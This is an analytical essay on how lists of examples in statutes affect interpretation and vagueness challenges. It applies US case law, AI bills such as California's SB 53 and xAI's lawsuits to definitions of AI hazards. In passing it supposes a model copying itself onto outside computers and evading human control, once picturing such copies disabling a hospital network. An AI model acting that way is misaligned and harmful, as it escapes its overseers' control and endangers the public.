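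The people who write federal laws seem to share much of the canons' logic. Tobia and colleagues report that the congressional staffers in Gluck and Bressman's survey knew the concept of *ejusdem generis* and relied on it, so many of them presumably expect a list to limit the general words beside it. The staffers also accepted the idea behind *expressio unius*, which may lead drafters and readers to misunderstand each other. A drafter who leaves rabbits out of a ban may intend to allow them, but many customers will assume that rabbits have to stay outside too.

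However, the survey was about canons that staffers knew and used. As Tobia and colleagues note, it did not test how they interpret rules when nobody mentions a canon. It also covered Congress, whereas most American AI lists with legal force come from the states.

### The size principle

Someone who hears that "Dalmatians, poodles and beagles" are welcome at an event will probably conclude that it is for dogs rather than for mammals in general. In 2001 the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths explained such judgments mathematically with what they called the size principle. The more examples fall inside a small class, the more strongly they support it over a larger class that also contains them.

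Suppose a reader has seen *n* examples, together called *X*, and is considering a possible class *h*. The number of things in the class is |*h*|, and *P*(*h*) is how likely the reader thought that class was before seeing any examples. For every class that contains all the examples,

*P*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*h*) / |*h*|ⁿ

The left side is how likely the class is once the reader has seen the examples, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A class that excludes any of the examples has zero probability.

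The division by |*h*|ⁿ assumes that somebody draws the examples at random from the class. In a class of ten things, each has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so the chance of a particular series of three is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10. In a class of forty, it is 1/40 × 1/40 × 1/40, which is 64 times smaller.

To apply this to a hazard definition, suppose that ten capabilities let a malicious person use a model as a weapon. A wider class of forty contains those ten and thirty dangers that need no malicious user, such as self-copying. At first the reader thinks the law is equally likely to mean either class. One example from the ten, such as help with a biological weapon, raises the probability of the narrow class to 80 percent. A second, such as an attack on a power grid, raises it to about 94 percent, and a third raises it to about 98.5 percent. If the law covered all forty, three examples drawn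 at random would all come from the ten only once in 64 tries.

One example from outside the ten reverses the result. If the drafters add evasion of human control, the narrow class no longer fits the list, and all the probability goes to the wider one. In the same way, the third example in Executive Order 14110 ruled out the theory that the order was only about misuse.

The initial probabilities matter too. A reader who starts out thinking the wider class nine times as likely as the narrow one, perhaps because the law has a broad purpose clause, will still favour the wider class by about 69 to 31 after one example. After three examples, the same reader will favour the narrow class by about 88 to 12. On this account, a long list can outweigh a broad purpose clause if every item falls within the same narrow class.

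The principle is less useful for distinguishing between classes of similar size. The earlier list of biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control fitted three classes, defined by severity, unstoppable harm and defeated safeguards. If the three are equally large, the formula does not change their relative probabilities, however many examples fit all three. A drafter would need an example that belongs to only one class.

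The gin question roughly tests the theory. If there were four times as many drinks of all kinds as alcoholic drinks, four alcoholic examples would favour the narrow class by more than 99 to 1, yet only 70 percent of people chose it in the legal setting. If most readers reasoned this way, nearly all of them should have excluded orange juice, although the share of people who chose an answer is not the same as one person's confidence in it. Perhaps some gave more weight to the word "beverages", which names the wider class. The formula can allow for this only by giving that class a higher initial probability.

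### How legislators choose examples

Legislators tend to choose examples of dangers that are frightening, familiar or easy for a majority to agree on. The executive order's examples came mainly from its security risks, not from the other harms it mentioned. SB 53's list came partly from negotiations with the bill's opponents. An item can therefore be missing because it was controversial or hard to describe, even if the drafters thought it belonged in the class.

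Suppose the ten weapon-like capabilities are the most alarming of the forty, and drafters always choose their examples from the most alarming ones. They would write the same kind of list whether they meant to cover ten capabilities or all forty. The list would therefore not help readers tell which class the drafters meant, however many examples it contained.

A reader may not know how the drafters chose their examples. The table shows how likely three readers think the narrow class is after seeing the examples, if each started at 50 percent. The first is sure that the drafters drew at random from the whole class. The second thinks it equally likely that they drew at random or picked from the ten most alarming capabilities. The third is sure that they picked from those ten.

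| Examples from the narrow class | Sure of a random draw | Unsure | Sure of a deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 62% | 50% |
| Two | 94% | 65% | 50% |
| Three | 98.5% | 66% | 50% |

The unsure reader's confidence never rises above two-thirds, even if the list grows to twenty items. A developer reasons like the first reader when arguing that the drafters would surely have mentioned self-copying if they had meant to cover it. A regulator reasons like the third when replying that the drafters mentioned only the worst cases. The developer and the regulator can agree on what every example means and still disagree about the law's scope.

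An example from outside a narrow class shows that a law isn't limited to that class, even if the drafters chose the example deliberately. Legislators who want to show that a law covers more than weapons will therefore do better to add one well-chosen example of another kind than five more weapons. They can also explain how they chose the examples. If they stated that the examples are the most severe known cases, readers would know not to treat them as a fair sample, although a developer might then argue that the law covers only equally severe dangers.

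### The comparison still to make

None of these surveys included AI engineers, safety teams or regulators as a separate group, and none used a list of AI hazards. Technical readers might agree with one another more than the public does because they know what the examples involve, or less because a specialist can see more ways in which a pathogen resembles a piece of malware. The results for law students do not show which is more likely, because those students had more education than the public but no special knowledge of gin or tableware.

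The surveys also did not compare how people read a vague standard with and without its examples. Drafters need that comparison because it would test the anchoring hypothesis. Tobia and colleagues instead compared most answers with chance, and Chen compared people who had read about a canon with people who had not.

A researcher could make this comparison with the invented notification law by giving half the participants the bare standard and the other half the open list. All participants would then decide whether the developer must report the self-copying model, and would explain their decisions. If readers of the open list disagreed, their explanations would show whether they had picked different common features. The researcher would need to repeat the test with several unlisted capabilities, because a list could easily produce agreement about truck bombs but not about self-copying.

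## When a list makes a law too vague, and when it saves one

American courts can strike down a provision they find too unclear, under a doctrine called void for vagueness that they derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The leading modern case, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), concerned a provision that listed four examples followed by a general standard about serious risk. Many hazard definitions also combine examples with a general standard, so a lawyer challenging one would probably start with *Johnson*.

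### Two tests, and a lighter version for business

In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court restated two tests for criminal laws. A law fails if ordinary people can't tell what it punishes, or if it is so "standardless that it invites arbitrary enforcement". The fair-notice test protects people trying to obey the law, while the arbitrary-enforcement test restrains the officials who apply it. In a separate opinion in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch added a separation-of-powers argument. Legislators have to debate and vote in public, but a vague law lets them hand the work of lawmaking to prosecutors and judges, who are much harder to hold to account.

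Examples could help a law pass both tests. A company whose model does one of the listed things will find it hard to claim it had no warning, and an official who acts against something quite unlike the listed items will have to explain why.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others. *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned an Illinois village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records and smoking accessories, argued that the wording was too vague, but the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It said economic regulation can be less precise than other law because businesses have good reason to read the rules before they act and can often ask officials what the rules mean. The Court also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, because the consequences of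 imprecision are "qualitatively less severe", but required more clarity in laws that threaten free speech.

Most AI statutes regulate companies and carry civil penalties, so courts would usually apply the lighter version of the vagueness doctrine when developers challenge them. Successful challenges to business regulations have also become rare. Justice Clarence Thomas traced this history in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Johnson*. The Court first used due process to strike down a law for vagueness in 1914, when it rejected Kentucky antitrust laws that depended on an article's "real value". It frequently did the same to other business regulations until the 1930s. After that, Thomas wrote, successful challenges to commercial rules "largely fell by the wayside".

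Gorsuch objects to the lighter test for civil laws. Civil penalties now include confiscatory fines, the loss of a professional licence or a home, and indefinite confinement, and he points out that some are harsher than felony punishments. He argues that if severity matters, courts should demand fair notice in civil cases too. No other justice joined his opinion. The four who voted with him in *Dimaya* applied the strict test because deportation is an unusually severe penalty, and they did not change the general rule for civil laws.

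His objection is stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53. SB 53's maximum penalty is small for a company that trains frontier models. SB 1047 tied its maximum penalties to the cost of training a model, so they were much closer to the fines he had in mind.

### Four crimes and a catch-all clause

Federal law bans convicted felons from having guns, and when *Johnson* reached the Court, the usual maximum sentence for breaking that ban was 10 years. But the Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 set a minimum of 15 years and a maximum of life for offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The Act counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives as violent felonies, along with any serious crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injuring someone. Lawyers call this risk-based catch-all the residual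 clause.

The Court had told judges applying the clause to consider "the ordinary case" of each earlier crime, rather than the offender's own conduct. It did so partly because the Act referred to convictions and partly because nobody could reliably reconstruct the facts of old cases. A judge therefore had to imagine a typical attempted burglary, estimate its danger, and decide whether it was dangerous enough to belong with the four listed crimes.

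The Supreme Court tried to make this work in four cases.

| Case | Crime | Main method | Violent felony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* (2007) | Attempted burglary in Florida | Compare its risk with that of a listed crime | Yes |
| *Begay* (2008) | Repeated drunk driving in New Mexico | Ask whether it resembles the listed crimes in kind as well as in risk | No |
| *Chambers* (2009) | Failing to report to prison | Consult statistics on violence by such offenders | No |
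| *Sykes* (2011) | Fleeing from police in a vehicle in Indiana | Use common sense, with statistics as confirmation | Yes |

In *James*, the majority treated the examples as a "baseline against which to measure the degree of risk". It reasoned that violence could follow if a police officer spotted an armed burglar or a homeowner gave chase. But a judge could just as easily imagine somebody shouting "Who's there?" and the burglar running away.

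In *Begay*, the Court used the same four examples differently. Drunk driving is plainly dangerous, so a comparison of risk alone might have brought it within the clause. The Court instead looked for what the listed crimes had in common and concluded that they typically involve "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" conduct, which drunk driving does not. Three years later, *Sykes* largely confined that test to crimes that do not require intent and returned to comparing levels of risk. Within four years, the Court had treated one list both as a measure of the risk required and as a sample of the kind of crime covered. A reader of the invented notification law faces the same choice about self-copying.

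The fifth case involved Samuel Johnson, whom the FBI was monitoring because of his involvement in a white-supremacist group. He told undercover agents that he had made explosives and planned to attack the Mexican consulate in Minnesota. He pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon and was sentenced to 15 years, based partly on an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The Court had to decide whether possessing such a gun is a violent felony in the ordinary case.

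The examples made this harder. Breaking into a house or making an extortionate demand does not itself injure anyone, but the burglar may meet a resident, and the extortionist may turn violent later. Since both crimes were on the list, the clause apparently covered some risks remote from the crime itself, perhaps including the risk that someone with an illegal shotgun would later use it in a robbery. Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, asked, "But how remote is too remote?" and found no answer in the clause.

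The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the residual clause because, as Scalia explained, judges did not know how to estimate the risk of an imagined ordinary case or how much risk was enough. He allowed that either uncertainty alone might be tolerable. He also cited the Court's own failures and the splits among lower courts as evidence that nobody could apply the clause consistently.

The government warned that dozens of laws using phrases such as "substantial risk" would be in doubt. Scalia replied that almost none of them tied such a phrase to "a confusing list of examples". Repeating a comparison from his dissent in *James*, he said that "shades of red" is clear on its own but confusing after a list such as "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue".

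That comparison depends heavily on navy blue. Light pink and maroon are helpful examples because some people might wonder whether they are shades of red. Navy blue clearly isn't one, so the reader has to suppose that "shades of red" means something other than it seems to. Extortion is probably the Act's closest equivalent to navy blue, since a person can commit it by letter. A list would avoid this problem if every item clearly met the general standard, though people could still disagree about what else the items shared.

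Thomas agreed that Johnson's sentence could not stand, but he thought judges could apply the clause. He read the examples as setting a low baseline for risk, and he also required the risk to be closely related to the crime. He concluded that possessing a shotgun did not qualify because it hurts nobody until the owner decides to do something else with the gun. This is a reasonable reading, and it shows that at least one justice who took the ordinary-case approach seriously could use the list. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, would have saved the clause by looking at what each offender had actually done.

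### Whether the list was to blame

*Johnson* left open whether the clause would have survived without its examples. Three years later, the Court considered a similar clause that had none. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two burglary convictions in California, and the government wanted to deport him for committing a "crime of violence". One part of that term's definition covered any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" that the offender may use physical force while committing it. To apply that part, judges again had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime.

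The government offered several reasons why this clause was clearer than the one in *Johnson*. Its argument about the list, which Chief Justice John Roberts supported in dissent, had four steps:

1. The four listed crimes in the Armed Career Criminal Act gave "contradictory and opaque indications" of what else counted as violent.
2. That confusion was part of what made the Act's residual clause too vague.
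3. The deportation clause had no listed crimes before it.
4. The deportation clause was therefore clearer, and the Court should uphold it.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that the listed crimes were too varied to help and that the deportation clause had no such list. But although the examples had failed to resolve the vagueness, she wrote, that "is hardly to say they caused the problem". If they had caused it, the *Johnson* Court could have told judges to ignore them and kept the rest of the clause. Without the examples, judges would still have to imagine an ordinary case of a crime and apply a fuzzy threshold to it, as they did under the deportation clause. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the deportation clause by five votes to four.

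The government also argued that lower courts had disagreed less often about the clause without examples. Kagan answered that those courts had split over car burglary, statutory rape, evading arrest and residential trespass. Courts evidently still disagreed without a list, but the number of splits doesn't show whether they would have disagreed more with one.

Kagan's argument shows that a clause can be too vague without any examples. Her claim that the list in *Johnson* "was not the culprit" is weaker. In explaining why nobody knew how much risk was enough, Scalia complained that the word "otherwise" forced judges to interpret the standard in light of the four crimes. The examples also raised the problem of remote harm.

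Judges also could not have ignored the list as easily as she suggested. In *Begay*, the Court had excluded drunk driving from the clause by comparing it with the listed crimes, and without that comparison the clause might have covered it. Roberts raised the concern that dropping the list would expand the law. Kagan replied that judges do not expand a statute by giving up an interpretive tool that doesn't work. But comparing crimes with the list had spared some defendants much longer sentences.

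In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court reached the same result as in *Dimaya*. The statute added punishment for using a gun in connection with a "crime of violence", which it defined in a clause worded almost the same as the one in *Dimaya*, again without examples. This time the government asked the Court to consider what the defendant had actually done. Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, accepted that this would avoid the vagueness problem but held that the text did not allow it, so the Court struck down the clause.

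| Law | What judges had to assess | List of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Career Criminal Act (*Johnson*) | An imagined ordinary case | Yes | Struck down |
| Deportation clause (*Dimaya*) | An imagined ordinary case | No | Struck down |
| Firearms clause (*Davis*) | An imagined ordinary case | No | Struck down |
| Typical laws against creating a "substantial risk" | What the person really did | Almost never a confusing one | The Court did not doubt them |

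Most hazard definitions combine a list of examples with an assessment of real facts, and the table has no row for a law of that kind. These cases therefore can't show that examples would make a hazard definition unconstitutional. They do support a weaker form of the second-puzzle hypothesis, because the justices spent years arguing about what four crimes had in common and the answer changed from case to case.

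### Lists that helped a law survive

In *Hoffman Estates*, a list helped the government. The village's guidelines named some of the items it meant, including roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. Flipside sold roach clips, so the shop knew that the ordinance covered part of its stock, even if the outer limits of "designed for use" with drugs were unclear. That defeated its claim that the ordinance was vague in every application.

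*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) involved a longer list and a criminal penalty. Federal law forbids giving "material support or resources" to foreign terrorist organisations. It defines such support as any property or service, "including" money, lodging, training, expert advice, weapons, explosives and several other things, but excluding medicine and religious materials. The challengers wanted to teach members of a Kurdish group how to use international law and petition the United Nations, and argued that they could not tell whether this was "training".

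All nine justices thought the law was clear enough, although three dissented on free-speech grounds. Congress had added definitions of several listed items, and the Court said these made the law clearer. Training, for example, meant teaching a "specific skill" as opposed to "general knowledge". Lessons in petitioning the United Nations fit that definition well. The Court did not have to decide which unlisted services the word "including" might cover, because the challengers' plans fell within the named items.

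This is good evidence that a list can give fair notice about the things it names, especially when the drafters define them, but weaker evidence that examples clarify the general words beside them. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) has the same limitation. The Court upheld a rule requiring drivers with dangerous cargo to avoid, "so far as practicable", congested streets, crowds, tunnels and several other places. The driver had taken his truck into a tunnel. He could tell from the list that tunnels counted, but it did not help him decide whether another route was practicable. Thomas mentions the case in *Johnson* but does not claim that the list saved the rule.

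Clear examples also don't guarantee that a court will uphold the general words. In 1921 the Court struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries. In *Johnson*, it relied on that case to reject the idea that a provision is valid whenever some conduct obviously falls within it. An honest grocer would have known that a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar was unreasonable, but not how much he could legally charge. Similarly, a developer could concede that help with a biological weapon is a serious risk to public safety and still complain that it can't tell whether self-copying is one.

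### "Sheep, or other cattle"

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, described a statute that imposed the death penalty for "stealing sheep, or other cattle". At the time, "cattle" covered far more animals than it does now, including some wild ones. The judges decided that the general words were "much too loose to create a capital offence" and applied the statute only to sheep. Parliament then passed a law extending the crime to "bulls, cows, oxen" and other animals by name.

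Gorsuch and Thomas disagree about what this story shows. Gorsuch calls it an early form of the vagueness doctrine, because the judges gave the word "cattle" no effect at all. Thomas thinks the judges were following a traditional rule that courts should read harsh criminal laws narrowly, which gave them no power to strike laws down. Gorsuch concedes that early courts often talked in Thomas's terms but thinks that what they did amounted to the vagueness doctrine. The difference hardly matters to a drafter. The judges could have used *ejusdem generis* to limit "cattle" to farm animals, but they apparently preferred to drop the catch-all and keep the example.

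Modern courts have also left the named items in force. The *Johnson* majority said that its decision did not affect burglary, arson, extortion or the use of explosives. Gorsuch noted in *Dimaya* that murder, rape and the other crimes named in the immigration statute remained grounds for deportation. He suggested that Congress could add more crimes by name or replace the residual clause with a measurable test, such as whether a felony carries a prison sentence of a certain length.

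The position of the general words in an AI law therefore affects what a company could win by challenging them. In the invented law's version with a catch-all clause, a court could strike out "other harm of comparable severity" and leave biological weapons and attacks on power grids in place. The open list is more vulnerable because its examples only illustrate the general standard, and if a court struck out that standard, they would have nothing to illustrate. A drafter can avoid this problem by making each named item sufficient on its own and putting the general words last, though that order makes a court more likely to use the items to limit those words.

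### An AI definition under *Johnson*

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to a large disaster in one of the listed ways. A developer challenging this definition under *Johnson* would have to show that it requires people to assess an imagined ordinary case.

On its face it does not. The developer is assessing a particular model, which it can test and whose safeguards it knows. The Court adopted the ordinary-case approach because judges were classifying old convictions, which nobody applying SB 53 has to do. Scalia did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct, and he recalled an old remark that people's fates often depend on "estimating rightly" a question of degree.

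However, forecasting a disaster also takes imagination. Suppose two engineers consider the model that can copy itself onto outside computers. One might picture the copies sitting idle until somebody deletes them, while the other pictures them spreading and disabling a hospital network. Their disagreement is similar to that between judges who imagine different attempted burglars.

But a prediction can be very uncertain even when its subject is clear. The engineers are arguing about one existing model, and further testing could show that one of them is wrong. More research could not have settled which attempted burglary was the ordinary one, because the Act did not specify whether to look for the most common kind, the average kind or something else.

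Some other AI texts came closer to making companies judge an imagined ordinary case. The first version of SB 1047 made developers judge a model's hazardous capabilities before training it, so they would have had to reason about what a typical model of that size can do. Executive Order 14110 covered models that someone "could easily" modify to make them dangerous, and a reader had to imagine the modifications. Even so, a company could try modifying a finished model and report what happened.

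The other uncertainty in *Johnson* was how much risk is enough, and SB 53 removes only part of it. The definition specifies how large the disaster has to be, but not how likely. A developer who puts the chance at one in ten thousand has to decide whether that is "material". Under *Johnson* and *Dimaya*, such a vague threshold is acceptable when people apply it to real facts.

The list in SB 53 also causes less trouble than the one in the Armed Career Criminal Act. It is closed, so nobody has to compare an unlisted danger with the listed ones. The severity threshold applies to every item, so an odd one such as theft can't mislead readers about how much harm is necessary. The early version of SB 1047 was more exposed because its catch-all clause required comparing unlisted dangers with the listed ones, which is the part of the *Johnson* problem that Scalia attributed to the examples.

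A successful challenge is even less likely because a developer who breaks SB 53 may face civil penalties but not prison. The industry is also small, and its lawyers follow bills closely, which fits the Court's reasons in *Hoffman Estates* for tolerating more vagueness in business regulation.

The duty to publish, however, could mean the law has to be clearer, because courts demand more clarity from laws that burden speech. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a November 9 decision on California's climate reporting requirements for companies. By two votes to one, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed the state to require figures for a company's own emissions. It held that a separate duty to report climate-related financial risks probably violates the First Amendment, because companies would have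 to make predictive and subjective judgments.

A developer could argue that assessing the risk of an AI disaster is at least as predictive as assessing climate risk, and then ask for the stricter vagueness test. California could reply that SB 53 mainly makes companies describe their own safety procedures, which is more like reporting their own emissions. The climate case was not about vagueness, so it supports only the developer's claim about prediction, not the request for the stricter test.

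### The lawsuits so far

The vagueness claim most relevant to lists of examples came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On December 29, 2025, it sued over California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information, but the law says it is not limited to those topics. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI complained that the law gave no guidance about which systems and datasets it covered or how much detail a company had to provide.

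Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to block the state's AI training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that even if "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", a precise list follows it. Scalia had used the words "standing alone" to make the opposite point, that adding examples can make a clear phrase confusing.

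xAI also objected that the list was open, so it had "no way of knowing what additional information" to include. Bernal answered that a law with no list of factors can be clear enough, so a law with an incomplete list probably is too. This works only if adding a list never makes a law less clear, which is what Scalia's colours were supposed to disprove. It is more convincing for this particular law. The twelve topics are things every summary must address, and a developer that covers them all has done most of what the law asks. The developer of a self-copying model gets no similar comfort from learning that biological weapons count.

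The ruling was also preliminary. Bernal left room for evidence about how the industry uses the law's terms, and he declined to consider types of system that xAI had not shown that it had. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the appeals judges seemed sceptical of the company at a hearing on November 18.

xAI brought another vagueness claim in Colorado, against a 2024 law on AI systems that discriminate in areas such as hiring and housing. The Colorado Sun (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the law "unconstitutionally vague" and alleging that it "invites arbitrary enforcement". As Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, explains, the company alleged that the state had left key terms undefined, among them "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination",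 for the attorney general to settle later. That seems overstated. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes a statutory definition of algorithmic discrimination and describes one of "high-risk" that names areas of decision-making such as education, employment and healthcare. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its own complaint relied on equal protection.

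HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge stayed enforcement of Colorado's law in April at both sides' request, before xAI had asked for a preliminary injunction. The state has since replaced it with a narrower law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

Other challenges to AI statutes have relied mainly on free-speech claims. In the U.S. District Court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), people who make political parodies argued that a California law on deceptive election content was vague and violated the First Amendment. WTOP News' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology* (2026) reports that California's election-deepfake law was blocked on free-speech grounds. In the Minnesota case, xAI argues that the state's definition of an "intimate part" is too broad because it covers parts of the body that people routinely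 show in public. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) lists no vagueness claim in that case.

| Case | Law | Vagueness claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X.AI v. Bonta*, federal court in California | Training-data disclosure | Unclear systems, datasets and level of detail; open list of topics | Judge refused to block the law in March 2026; appeal argued in November |
| *X.AI v. Weiser*, federal court in Colorado | Algorithmic discrimination | Key terms allegedly undefined | Enforcement stayed in April 2026; state later replaced the law |
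| *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal court in California | Deceptive election content | Raised alongside free-speech claims | Decided in August 2025; law blocked on free-speech grounds |
| *X.AI v. Ellison*, federal court in Minnesota | "Nudification" technology | None listed; the claim is overbreadth | Judge refused to block the law in September 2026; xAI appealed |

None of these cases concerns a list of dangerous capabilities, so none directly tests a hazard definition. Vagueness claims can still succeed against civil rules for technology companies. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided eight days after Bernal's ruling, the Ninth Circuit kept parts of California's design code for children's online services on hold. The code's limits on using children's data and on manipulative design did not "clearly delineate the proscribed conduct".

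Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts are more worried about xAI's free-speech argument against California's disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, than about its vagueness claim. A broad First Amendment ruling could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling that "high-level summary" is too vague would do less damage to those laws, because it would depend on the wording of Assembly Bill 2013.

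## Lists in chemical, drug, pesticide and pathogen law

Laws on chemicals, drugs, pesticides and pathogens have combined lists with general standards for decades. Their drafters have had to deal with new dangers that the lists did not cover. Most AI statutes are too recent for their drafters to have faced this problem.

### A general ban with a list beside it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons using a general standard. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may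 therefore store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a shell.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of particular chemicals and families of chemicals. Governments must declare certain activities involving these chemicals and accept inspections. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) reproduces the treaty's warning that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a poison on none of the schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

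This is nearly the reverse of the arrangement suggested earlier for AI, in which an open list would set the duty to test and a closed list would set the penalties. The treaty's ban can be broad because it depends on a bad purpose, which protects people who handle poisons innocently. The declaration duties fall on honest chemical companies, which need to know exactly what to report. Most AI duties do not depend on a bad purpose, so broad wording is harder to accept in them.

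The treaty also includes criteria for choosing the listed chemicals. Under the guidelines in OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), governments should consider, for Schedule 1, whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it is structurally close to a listed chemical with comparable properties, and whether it has any real peaceful use. Courts therefore don't have to infer the criteria from the list, as the justices tried to do with burglary and extortion. A legislature regulating AI could publish similar criteria even if it kept its list closed.

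### Adding the Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Governments identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied. The poison was not on any schedule. Alexander Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, describes what followed in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022).

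The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia submitted a rival one in November. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. Under the treaty, governments then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to a conference of all the member states. In November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal and a reduced version of Russia's by consensus. Governments did not have to ratify the changes, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains, but the changes could not take effect until 180 days after formal notification. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

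Russia's proposal covered seven molecules of the main Novichok types, along with some other groups of chemicals. The joint proposal described two families so broadly that, according to Kelle, they included about 300 billion possible molecules even without ring-shaped variants. Critics complained that some of these molecules might not be very toxic and that two families might be too few.

The second criticism soon proved correct. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The list covered hundreds of billions of chemicals, but OPCW (2020) reported that it did not include the poison, which resembled chemicals in two of the new entries.

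The omission had limited consequences. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that governments by then had to declare the agent used in Salisbury but not the one used on Navalny, though using either was equally illegal. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete but still considers the schedules useful for verification. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, SB 53 has no general ban covering what its list omits.

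A list can also reveal information that its drafters want to keep secret. According to Kelle, nobody in the open literature had previously connected the joint proposal's example molecules with Novichoks. An AI law might reveal sensitive information if it described a particular dangerous technique in detail, but mentioning only "cyberattacks" reveals little.

### The poisoned doorknob

Broad definitions can also cover cases that nobody had in mind. To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a 1998 law that made it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, with a definition much like the treaty's. The Supreme Court considered the scope of that definition in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

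Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend avoided the chemicals every time but once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with using a chemical weapon.

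The government argued that Bond's chemicals met the definition of chemical weapons because they were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, rejected this reading because states normally prosecute local assaults and Congress had not clearly indicated that it wanted to take over such cases. He also thought that "an educated user of English" would not describe Bond's crime as involving a chemical weapon. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his warning that, under the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

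Roberts also made some use of the treaty's list. He observed that Bond's chemicals bore "little resemblance to the deadly toxins" that most concerned the treaty's drafters, and he cited a description of the annex that contains the schedules, though he acknowledged that the annex was "nonexhaustive". The treaty states that the listed chemicals don't define a chemical weapon, but they still gave him an idea of the scale of danger the drafters had in mind. This is only modest support for the anchoring hypothesis, because he gave more weight to what Bond had done with the chemicals than to what they were.

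Three justices agreed that Bond should win but thought the law plainly covered her. They would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her. In a passage quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States*, Justice Scalia, one of the three, objected that judges could now set aside a statutory definition whenever there was "dissonance" between it and the ordinary meaning of the defined word.

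If Scalia is right, drafters should choose the label of a hazard definition as carefully as its contents. A judge might hesitate to apply "catastrophic risk" to something trivial, but "covered model" has no everyday meaning that could narrow its definition. However, *Bond* depended heavily on the division of power between the federal government and the states, so a developer could not use that part of its reasoning against a California statute. SB 53's severity threshold also already excludes minor injuries like the burned thumb in *Bond*.

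### Substances similar to listed drugs

American drug law lists controlled drugs in five schedules, and in the 1980s underground chemists avoided them by slightly altering the listed molecules. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on "controlled substance analogues". The law covers an unlisted substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. Most courts also require a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended one. If the substance is meant for human consumption, federal law treats it like a drug in the strictest schedule.

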